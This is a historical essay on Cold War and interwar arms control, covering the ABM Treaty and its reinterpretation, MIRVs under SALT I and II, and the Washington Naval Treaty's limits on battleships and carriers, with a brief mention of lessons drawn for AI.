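In June 1967 President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained that missile defences were dangerous because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences, and because a country that felt protected might be readier to strike first. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Johnson had held back from full ABM development to leave time for talks, and he asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials. Kosygin would not discuss defences alone, and he thought it unrealistic to cut military spending during the Vietnam War. McNamara's argument was already familiar to the Soviets. An American briefing for NATO allies that March, *NAC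 ABM Briefing* (1967), reported that Soviet officials and scholars had understood it well enough to publish rebuttals defending ABMs as legitimate defensive weapons.

In September 1967 McNamara explained in a speech why no defence could protect the country from a Soviet attack, and then announced a $5 billion system called Sentinel to guard against China's much smaller force. Maurer (2018) explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Johnson feared conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences without a Soviet promise to do the same. Many people near the planned sites did not want nuclear-armed interceptors beside their cities. In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same equipment at 12 sites and gave priority to missile silos.

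By 1969 many senators had turned against missile defence. They objected to its cost and doubted that it would work, and the Vietnam War had made them suspicious of new weapons. That August the Senate split 50 to 50 on money for the first Safeguard sites, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie in the programme's favour.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki that November. In April 1970 the Americans offered, among other things, to let each side defend only its capital. Burr thinks that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, may have expected a Soviet refusal, which would have helped them persuade Congress to approve more sites. The Soviet delegation liked the idea. The administration spent much of 1971 trying to back out of its own proposal. It asked for four American sites against one Soviet site, then three, then two. Kissinger privately admitted that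 he had "no military rationale" for the sites at missile fields. He was asking for them because the administration had already requested the money and he wanted to put pressure on Moscow.

In April 1972, on the flight back from a ski trip the two delegations took to Lapland, the American negotiator Raymond Garthoff and two Soviet colleagues discussed a compromise. It gave each country one missile-defense site to protect its capital and one to protect a missile field. Brezhnev read the proposal to Kissinger in Moscow about a week later. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 26 May, along with an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, and the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

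The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) bans any defence of the whole national territory. Its main exceptions and supporting rules were:

- Each side could have two defended areas, each with a radius of 150 kilometres and no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors.
- Neither side could build launchers that reloaded rapidly, or convert anti-aircraft weapons to shoot down strategic missiles.
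- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could not guide interceptors over the interior.
- Each side would check the other with its own satellites and other instruments, and neither would interfere with them.

A protocol of July 1974 reduced the deployment areas allowed to each country from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States kept the site guarding missile silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Grand Forks site became fully operational in October 1975, and Congress almost immediately voted to close it.

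### A stalemate while the technology was improving

Missile defence technology was still advancing in 1972. The tracking radars of the early 1960s used mechanically turned dishes and could each follow only one target, while Safeguard's radars steered their beams electronically and could follow many at once. The Pentagon was already planning a successor with thousands of short-range interceptors beside the silos and hundreds of small radars, so that destroying one or two radars would no longer blind the system.

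Maurer found that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed American strengths in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing would eventually produce a system far better than anything the Soviet Union could build.

Attack and defence were, however, in a stalemate, because for the foreseeable future either side could cancel out a nationwide defence by adding warheads and decoys, including several warheads on one missile. Soviet planners seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In August 1970 the CIA reported that Moscow had scaled back its own system, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the defences.

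Fear of American technology is another likely reason for the Soviet change of mind after Glassboro. Soviet negotiators raised Safeguard from the first round of talks, and Cameron calls ABM systems "the area of greatest Soviet concern" in the 1971 framework for an agreement. After the talks stalled in late 1970, Moscow pressed for a treaty on defences before one on offensive missiles. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can doubt that defences will work and still worry that its rival will make them work. However, most of the evidence comes from American files, and Maurer notes that historians have few Soviet documents.

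The American signature is harder to explain, because a clear leader would be expected to refuse a ban. Maurer argues that the United States led in technology but could not turn its lead into working sites. By autumn 1969 Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for 12 sites, so they supported a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to as many sites as Congress would allow the United States. When senators seemed more willing to pay for silo defences in 1970, the two men tried to loosen the American offer. An opponent's fear and a reluctant legislature thus explain much of what the popular account attributes to maturity.

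The two sides therefore made unequal concessions. The Soviet Union gave up the chance to extend a system it had already begun to build, while the United States gave up a system that Congress was unlikely to fund. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, predicted that American critics would complain that the treaty left the United States with a "worthless" defence of its missiles and a "useless" one of Washington.

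### Limits on systems that did not yet exist

The negotiators also tried to control future technology. In July 1971 the State Department's representative on the American delegation asked Washington whether the treaty should cover weapons such as lasers, which he said sounded like "Buck Rogers", the science-fiction hero. Pentagon representatives thought it unwise to let an agreement with Moscow block new technology. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, wanted to cover every conceivable system, because otherwise the arms race would move to whatever the treaty left out. The Joint Chiefs opposed such limits, while Packard supported them. Kissinger wanted to postpone the question, since future systems would not be an "operational problem" until the 1980s.

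In August 1971 Nixon instructed the American delegation to seek a ban on developing, testing or deploying any future system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. For fixed systems on land, the delegation was to seek a ban only on deploying new technology, because the administration wanted to continue its work on ground-based lasers. Nixon also told the delegation to avoid detailed discussion, which might draw Soviet attention to that work.

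The Soviet side accepted the ban on mobile systems, which became Article V of the treaty, but resisted a general rule about future technology. Aleksander Shchukin, a Soviet negotiator, objected that "prohibiting something unknown" would make the subject of the treaty uncertain. Over the winter the two sides settled on a separate text, Agreed Statement D, in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). If either country created a system "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two would discuss specific limits on it and adopt them by amending the treaty. Neither could deploy such a system in the meantime.

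| Type of system | Research | Development and testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, 1972 technology | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Two areas, later one |
| Fixed on land, new technology | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Banned unless both sides agreed |
| At sea, in the air, in space or mobile on land | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

Article V and Statement D are examples of early limits, since neither country had deployed a space-based interceptor or an ABM laser. Neither provision restricted laboratory research, which satellites could not monitor and Laird's department wanted to continue. Maurer argues that Pentagon officials accepted the treaty partly because they saw it as temporary. It would hold back Soviet deployments while American research continued, and it allowed either side to leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had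 jeopardised its "supreme interests".

### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the 1985 reinterpretation

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) included work on lasers and interceptors in orbit, which Article V forbade the United States to test. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984), Bethe, Garwin and colleagues judged SDI unlikely ever to protect the whole country and warned that it would set off a major expansion of the arms race.

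In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. Article II defines an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer argued that the ban in Article V applied only to those three components, so the United States could develop and test lasers even in space. On his reading, only Statement D dealt with new technology, and it restricted deployment. His supporters argued that the negotiators would not have needed Statement D if the treaty itself already covered future systems.

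Defenders of the traditional reading replied that Article II defines a system by its purpose, which is to counter strategic missiles, and that "currently" implies that the components may change. The stated purpose of Statement D is to ensure that both sides keep the existing ban on deployment, which makes little sense unless the ban already covered new systems. The defenders thought Statement D was needed to settle what would happen to new systems on fixed land sites, which the parties could develop but not deploy.

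The negotiating record mostly supports the traditional reading. In December 1971, Garthoff had proposed the words "currently consisting of" in place of a Soviet suggestion of "consisting of", so that the definition would not be limited to existing components. On 26 January 1972, a Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, told Garthoff that the Soviet side accepted the American position on future systems "entirely", provided that it went into a joint interpretation rather than the treaty. But two weeks earlier, Grinevsky had hinted that other members of his delegation, presumably the military ones, disagreed.

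The administration maintained that its new reading was legally correct but said that SDI would follow the traditional one for the time being. From late 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that the traditional reading prohibited, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. Maurer adds that the new technologies were not mature enough to be worth testing or deploying anyway. Podvig (2013), a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, judges that SDI "failed to produce any result". Article V therefore survived the dispute partly because Congress defended it and partly because the United States had little ready to put into orbit.

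The Soviet Union broke the treaty more plainly by building a huge early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites found it under construction in 1983. Soviet officials denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The radar rules worked as the negotiators had hoped, because a nationwide defence would have needed several such radars, each taking years to build in full view of satellites.

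### Why the treaty ended

Before the treaty was signed, the United States warned that it might have grounds to withdraw if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

By the late 1990s, interceptors no longer needed nuclear warheads. In June 1984, on the fourth attempt, an American test interceptor had destroyed a mock warhead by colliding with it in space, and later interceptors had better sensors and computers. American planners were also now mainly concerned about a few missiles from North Korea, which would not swamp a defence as thousands of Soviet warheads would have done, so the old cost comparison no longer settled the argument.

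The Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited national defence, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect on 13 June 2002. His administration wanted to test at sea and in the air, and to place interceptors in Alaska, which the treaty's limits on sites did not allow. Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, a news summary from the time, identified Article V as the provision the administration found most restrictive.

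The treaty lasted almost thirty years, but its history fits poorly with the claim that limits last when states sign them after a technology matures. Apart from the Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk, both governments complied while effective defences were out of reach, and the United States withdrew once it thought they were becoming feasible. Maurer sees the withdrawal as the natural result of what Laird and Packard had wanted in 1972. Another possible explanation is political. Russia in 2001 was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so Washington had less reason to fear that it would respond with a new build-up.

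In 2026 the United States is working on Golden Dome, a national missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The plans include interceptors in orbit, which Article V of the treaty would have barred the United States from even testing.

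## Multiple warheads and the SALT agreements

The Interim Agreement, which together with the ABM Treaty became known as SALT I, froze the number of each country's missile launchers for five years. A launcher is a silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires one missile. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them, but by 1972 the number of launchers was a poor guide to the number of warheads. The United States was refitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets, and the agreement did not limit them.

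### How one missile reaches several targets

The first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) carried one warhead each. By the early 1960s engineers could put a cluster of warheads on one missile, but they all fell on the same target. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) can send each warhead to a different target. When its main engines burn out, a small platform called a bus flies on through space with its own guidance and thrusters. It turns, adjusts its speed and releases one warhead, then manoeuvres again before it releases the next. Where each warhead lands depends on its speed and direction at release, so small differences are enough to send warheads to separate targets. If a warhead has 25 minutes left to fly, a sideways push of 50 metres per second moves its point of impact by roughly 75 kilometres.

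The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarises a formerly secret history from the Livermore laboratory, which dates the key advances to 1962. By then, designers could make hydrogen warheads small enough for a light missile, and rocket engineers had upper stages that could place several satellites in different orbits. Engineers developed the bus directly from those stages. In 1966 the United States decided to enlarge the third stage of its Minuteman missile to carry the extra weight.

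The new version, Minuteman III, had three warheads of about 170 kilotons each, while Minuteman I had carried a single warhead of 1,200 kilotons. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, so the three small warheads could destroy about four-fifths as much area as the large one with less than half the energy. Commanders could also aim them at three different places. The yield-to-weight ratio of strategic warheads had almost stopped rising by 1963, but the missile force as a whole was still improving quickly.

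### Why tests were easier to check than deployed missiles

Engineers cannot rely on a bus until they have seen it release warheads in flight, and such flights are hard to hide. Radars can follow the separate objects as they fall, and receivers can pick up the measurements that a test missile radios to its engineers. The first Minuteman III flew about 5,000 miles on 16 August 1968, from Florida to a target near Ascension Island in the Atlantic, according to Hill Air Force Base's *Aug. 16 marks 50th anniversary of first Minuteman III launch*. A test programme also takes many flights. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, found in American archives that by June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more over the next year.

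Once a missile is deployed, a satellite can photograph the lid of its silo but not the warheads under its nose cone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) warned that a silo might contain one warhead or more than a dozen. The only sure way to count them would be to let foreign inspectors see the missile with its shielding off. The Soviet government opposed such visits, and the report suggested that even the United States might be reluctant to allow them.

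The report warned of a "point of no return". Once one side had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, the other would have to assume that deployment was under way and respond. In October 1969 the subcommittee thought that neither side had reached that point but that little time was left.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1965 | President Johnson authorises the American MIRV programme |
| 16 August 1968 | First American flight test |
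| April 1970 | Each side proposes a partial ban on MIRVs |
| Summer 1970 | The United States finishes its main series of tests |
| 19 August 1970 | The first ten Minuteman IIIs go on alert in North Dakota |
| May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign SALT I |
| Summer 1973 | First Soviet flight tests |
| 1974 | Soviet deployment begins |

A ban on MIRV tests would have had gaps. Witnesses told the subcommittee that the Soviet Union might fly a bus but release only one warhead, launch from deep inside its territory, or surround the warheads with metal strips to confuse radar. Most of them therefore wanted to stop tests of simple clusters as well. The subcommittee thought a lasting ban would also need rules about how each side flew its other missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on inspections. Nixon's outside committee on arms control, led by the banker John McCloy, and a group of scientists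 who advised Kissinger judged that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspections. The 1952 consultants had made a similar argument for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests.

### The proposals of 1969 and 1970

In January 1967, State Department officials suggested a ban on testing new strategic weapons. Kieninger writes that Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a MIRV ban but left it out of their plans for the talks to avoid a fight with the military. The first talks were due in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August stopped them.

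Nixon took office the following January. That spring Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by building no more missile launchers or missile defences and ending MIRV tests. Smith's agency calculated that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of 400 SS-9s, its largest missiles, and aim all 3,200 at the Minuteman silos.

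The National Security Council discussed the idea in June. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon called Smith's proposal a "gimmick", but he also asked why the United States should not stop testing for a year. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected that the Americans were not yet satisfied with their MIRVs, while the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs. When Nixon asked why MIRVs mattered, Wheeler answered that they could hit more targets. Smith said both countries would be worse off in ten years if both had them, because Soviet missiles could carry heavier loads.

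The Americans did not know how far ahead they were. The Soviet Union was testing clusters of warheads, and some Pentagon officials thought these might work as MIRVs. Defence Secretary Laird told the meeting that if the Soviet tests had succeeded, as Moscow seemed to believe, the Soviet Union had moved ahead. The first Soviet MIRV test was four years away. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, from the year after SALT I, record an intelligence briefing that the Soviets had still not tested one.

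Nixon forbade Smith to offer his plan to the Soviet delegation. Neither side raised MIRVs in the first round of talks in Helsinki that winter. Smith thought the Soviets might have been waiting for Congress to force the issue.

By then 113 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored resolutions calling for a halt to MIRV tests. In April 1970, a week before the talks resumed in Vienna, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution by Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican. It urged Nixon to propose that both countries immediately suspend deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Inside the administration, Spiers (1970) told a senior State Department colleague in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban combined with very low limits on missile defences would best serve American security.

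Each side then proposed a partial ban in Vienna.

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American proposal would have stopped the Soviet Union before its first MIRV test, while the United States, which had already conducted many, could have kept making the parts. It also required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, and its bans on production and deployment would have relied on trust, because neither activity was visible from outside.

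In briefing notes from May 1972, which the National Security Archive has published, Kissinger's office blamed Soviet terms for the failure and described testing and deployment as the activities that were easiest to verify. Kieninger argues instead that Nixon needed an offer that would satisfy Congress, and that Kissinger added inspections and left production out of the ban so that Moscow would reject it. McCloy made a similar complaint to Nixon in June 1970, writing that the inspection demand left the United States open to the charge that its offer was unreasonable.

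Kieninger's evidence about American motives is strong, but his sources are American, so they cannot show whether Moscow would have accepted a better offer. The Soviet proposal was no easier for Washington to accept than the American one was for Moscow. Neither government proposed the obvious compromise, a flight-test ban without inspectors.

The Vienna round ended in mid-August 1970 (State Department, *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*). Less than a week later, the Air Force put its first ten Minuteman IIIs on alert at Minot, North Dakota (Kimmell, *Minuteman III's 50th Anniversary*). American testing was complete, so a test ban would now have left the United States as the only country with MIRVs, and the Soviet side could no longer accept a ban.

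### What the Interim Agreement counted

The agreement forbade either side to start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 but gave no totals for land-based missiles, so published figures differ slightly. The usual figures are given below, and the Soviet figure for land-based launchers includes silos that were still under construction.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
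| Land-based ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine launchers allowed if old launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |

The last row does not change the totals, because a country could add submarine tubes only by scrapping the same number of older launchers, most of them ICBM silos. The agreement left out bombers, of which the United States had far more. It also allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles, including with MIRVs.

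The Minuteman force shows the effect. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, each with one warhead, and planned to replace 550 of them with Minuteman III, starting with the 150 at Minot. *On alert for nearly 50 years* (Minot Daily News, 2019) puts the estimated cost of the Minot conversion at about $450 million, including missiles.

| | Silos | Warheads before | Warheads after |
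|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted with Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Not refitted | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,100 |

A Soviet analyst counting silos would have found 1,000 before and after, although the number of warheads had more than doubled.

The extra warheads also meant that an attacker could destroy more missiles than it launched. Suppose it aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, to allow for failures and misses. With one warhead per missile it needs 2,000 missiles, two for each one it might destroy. With three warheads per missile it needs 667, and with eight it needs 250. Land-based MIRVs therefore gave each side a reason to fire first in a crisis, since its missiles were valuable targets in their silos and could each destroy several of the enemy's if it launched them in time.

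Kissinger presented the omission as an American advantage. In June 1972 he told senators that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States was ahead. His deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the United States would have about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700. Both men expected the lead to last the five years of the agreement.

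### Kissinger's second thoughts

By the spring of 1973 Kissinger was more worried. In a memorandum quoted by the Office of the Historian, he told Nixon that whether to limit MIRVs was the "central and most difficult issue" in the next round of talks. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could eventually carry more warheads, so unlimited MIRVs might leave the United States at a disadvantage. Smith's agency had made the same prediction in 1969.

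Kissinger gave Nixon several options in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. One would have stopped all Soviet deployment of land-based MIRVs in exchange for the United States leaving 200 Minuteman missiles unconverted. The State Department wanted a complete freeze, mainly to show Congress that the administration had tried. The Pentagon preferred to ban MIRVs on heavy missiles and let each side put them on 550 light ones, the number of Minuteman IIIs the United States planned to have.

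In May 1973 Kissinger proposed that Brezhnev halt Soviet tests of land-based MIRVs for the life of the Interim Agreement. Brezhnev flatly refused, and the tests began that summer. In August Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In December 1974 he told reporters that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

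Kissinger returned to the subject in *A New Approach to Arms Control* (Time, 1983), writing that equal numbers of missiles had been adequate insurance against surprise attack while each missile had one warhead. He still defended the 1972 terms, arguing that American leads in warheads and bombers had offset the Soviet lead in launchers. But only the United States had MIRVs in 1972, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own just two years later.

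### Counting tested missiles as armed ones

Brezhnev and President Ford agreed on a new framework at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The MIRV ceiling was above American plans, which then called for 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidon missiles on submarines. It restrained the Soviet Union only in the long run, since Soviet deployment had barely begun.

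A ceiling on MIRVs again raised the problem of telling which silos held them. The negotiators solved it by returning to flight tests. Kissinger (1975), in *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*, reported a "major move" by the Soviets on how to count missiles they had tested both with MIRVs and with single warheads. The SALT II treaty, which Brezhnev and President Carter signed in June 1979, set a general rule that if a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it actually carried. Every launcher of a type that could fire such a missile counted too.

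The rule resolved any doubt against the country that had caused it. If the Soviet Union tested a missile with six warheads and then deployed 100 copies with one warhead each, all 100 counted against its MIRV limit. American observers needed only to watch the tests, as supporters of a ban had proposed in 1969, and did not have to see inside the silos.

SALT II also limited each side to 820 launchers for land-based missiles with MIRVs, and barred it from adding warheads to existing types of ICBM. A new type could carry no more than ten. The Soviet Union reached 818 MIRV launchers, so the limit probably stopped it from building more. But the limit was high, and the missiles in those 818 launchers could carry more than 5,000 warheads. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute lecture, the treaty's ceilings were far above existing forces and gave the Soviet Union the right to deploy 1,200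 more weapons.

Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Reagan attacked it during his presidential campaign, but his administration observed its limits until 1986.

A ban on land-based MIRVs came closest to succeeding after the Cold War. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) allowed American and Soviet inspectors to count the warheads on selected missiles, which Moscow had refused in 1970. In January 1993, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have eliminated every land-based missile with MIRVs. Submarines could keep theirs because a hidden submarine is a much poorer target for a first strike.

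START II never took effect. The US Senate approved it in January 1996, and the Russian parliament followed in 2000 on condition that the United States accept related agreements on missile defence, which the Senate never voted on. On 14 June 2002, a day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty became final, Russia announced that START II no longer bound it. The Air Force still reduced its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each, finishing in 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LGM-30 Minuteman III*. Russia kept MIRVs on many of its land-based missiles.

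### Two readings of SALT I

One explanation for SALT I is that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree because the numbers they were limiting had levelled off. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* applies a version of this argument to AI. It argues that by the 1970s nuclear capabilities had settled at the point where either side could destroy the other. It calls it "absurd" to think that either the United States or China would hold back its own AI before an obvious plateau.

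American launcher numbers had levelled off. The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBM launchers in the 1960s and, according to the 1972 briefing notes, had no plans for more and "no ongoing program but MIRV". The Soviet Union, by contrast, had more than 1,600 built or under construction by 1972, although in late 1966 American officials had expected it to have at most about 550 by mid-1968. It had rejected an American offer of a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and Kieninger argues that its leaders would negotiate only after they had caught up. Parity therefore explains their later willingness to negotiate better than a plateau in launcher numbers does.

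Kissinger also described a nuclear stalemate between the two countries. He told the senators in June 1972 that more power no longer necessarily brought more usable political strength. In the same briefing he praised the American lead in MIRVs. Neither country stopped paying for new advantages, though leaders who believed in a stalemate might be expected to.

The other reading is that SALT I failed because it left out the part of the technology that was changing fastest. The Foreign Policy Research Institute lecture concludes that Cold War arms control did not slow the arms race, and that neither side gave up a weapon it really wanted. By 1990 each country had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. Facini (2023), in *New information tool on nuclear weapons*, observes that negotiators favour numerical limits because these limits make progress easier to measure, but that some of the most effective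 agreements have restricted types of weapon, such as the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles.

Both readings are right about part of the agreement. The launcher limits held for their five-year term, and both governments kept observing them after they expired in October 1977. Without the limits, the Soviet Union might have gone on building silos, each of which could later have held a missile with MIRVs. But the limits did not cover warheads, and the number of warheads grew quickly while they were in force.

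MIRVs were easier to limit in 1969 than in 1973, because neither country had deployed them in 1969 and both could watch for tests. Their omission therefore does not show that they were too new to limit. Uncertainty about Soviet progress made American officials more cautious, which gives some support to the view that new technologies are hard to limit. But the larger obstacle was that Nixon and Kissinger thought the United States was ahead and wanted to stay ahead. By the time they changed their minds, the Soviet Union was about to catch up and would accept only equal limits.

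### Schelling's criticism and the replies to it

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of arms control, complained in the winter of 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks". In Cameron's summary, Schelling thought its purpose was to make a first strike pointless, and he believed the 1972 agreements had served that purpose well. Since then, he wrote, negotiators had argued about numbers and neglected what made weapons dangerous in a crisis, such as the ratio of warheads to targets, the warheads' accuracy and speed, and whether a government could recall them after launch.

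Cameron, who explains the agreements mainly by politics, replies that Schelling judged the talks by an aim their participants did not put first. American leaders also had to convince their allies that the United States would still defend them now that the Soviet Union had as many missiles. New weapons helped reassure the allies and win support from conservatives at home, who might otherwise have opposed the treaties. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, pointed out that American officials had told the allies that the United States was ahead in quality and could not now tell them that quality made no difference.

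Maurer replies, as Cameron also reports, that leaving technology unrestricted was a deliberate and sensible choice. The agreement capped the Soviet build-up in numbers and moved the competition to technology, where the United States was strong.

Cameron's reply explains why American leaders kept MIRVs, but he accepts that their military value was doubtful and that they brought the kind of instability Schelling feared. Maurer's argument fits the missiles' accuracy and electronics better than it fits MIRVs, because the Soviet Union matched MIRVs within about four years of their first deployment and had larger missiles to carry them. Schelling's account has a weakness too, since he dated the wrong turn to the years after 1972. The first Minuteman IIIs had already been on alert for almost two years when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the launcher freeze he admired.

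## Battleships and aircraft carriers in the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed fifty years before SALT I, limited an established weapon, the battleship, and a new one, the aircraft carrier. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922. The signatories, date and politics were the same for both kinds of ship, so the treaty allows a closer comparison of old and new weapons than two separate agreements could.

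### What the treaty limited

The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than a carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. In practice this meant battleships and battlecruisers, which had similar guns but usually less armour and more speed. The full text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these ceilings:

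| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital ship ratio for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy was 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a US Navy history (Somogyi and Blanton 2022), gives 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, the figures in the first American proposal.

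No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Construction of new capital ships would stop until November 1931, ten years after the conference opened, except that Britain could build two immediately, the United States could finish two it had already started, and France and Italy could begin replacing old ships in 1927.

A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons and use the hulls of capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. Navies normally could not replace a carrier until it was 20 years old. The treaty classed carriers already built or under construction as experimental, so navies could replace them at any age. Somogyi and Blanton describe these ships as exempt from the carrier limits, but the treaty waives only the age rule and requires the replacements to fit within the total tonnage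 limit.

The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, although the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed such limits on the conference's opening day. His plan would have allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan 60 per cent of those figures (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), and the dispute ended with a limit only on the size of each ship. A cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns.

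Britain also wanted to abolish submarines. New Zealand's delegate, Salmond, reported in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922) that Germany had kept only nine or ten at a time near the British coast during the war, yet Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to fight them. When the proposal failed, Britain refused to limit the ships that hunted submarines. Ford says the Washington conference gave the United States, Britain and Japan equal submarine tonnage, but the conference set no submarine total. The London treaty of 1930 set one of 52,700 tons for each country, according to the text NavWeaps reproduces in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

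Hughes did not propose a limit on naval aircraft, because countries could easily adapt commercial aircraft for naval use. In December 1921 the conference's aircraft experts concluded that the five powers could not draw up rules for using aeroplanes in war, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Air Forces*.

### How far each technology had come

By 1921 navies knew what a battleship was for, but its size and guns were still growing. Britain's Dreadnought, completed in 1906, displaced about 18,000 tons and had 12-inch guns. The American Maryland, completed in 1921, displaced 32,600 tons and had 16-inch guns, and Britain's battlecruiser Hood displaced 41,200 tons. Britain had designed ships of about 48,000 tons, and both Britain and Japan were planning 18-inch guns. Growth levelled off in the 1920s mostly because of the treaty and tight budgets.

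Carriers were at a much earlier stage of development. Britain had used them in war only on a small scale, as in July 1918, when seven aircraft from the carrier Furious attacked a German airship base. The first American carrier, Langley, was a converted coal ship with a top speed of about 15 knots, too slow to keep up with the battle fleet. The fighters that flew from it in 1922 could not reach 120 miles an hour.

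The treaty limited carriers early in their development, but the ceiling was generous. Hughes had proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan, and the final limits were 69 per cent higher. The American allowance was about twelve times the tonnage of Langley, the only carrier the United States had.

### Why the powers agreed

The United States offered Britain equality when it had a good chance of overtaking Britain, even though a country that expects to win an arms race has little reason to stop it. Salmond reported that the Americans had spent $332 million on 15 unfinished capital ships. He included all 15 among the 30 American ships to be destroyed, but the treaty let the United States finish two of them and convert another two into carriers.

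Cost is the most common explanation for the treaty. Somogyi and Blanton describe a United States in recession, where voters had rejected President Wilson's plan for a larger navy. As with missile defence half a century later, the United States could build more than its rival, but Congress might not pay for it. Britain was in a worse position. Goldstein's chapter in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) lists revolts in Ireland and India, fighting in Egypt and Afghanistan, and labour unrest at home. The British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, feared that a failed conference would force the country into a global arms race, according to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*.

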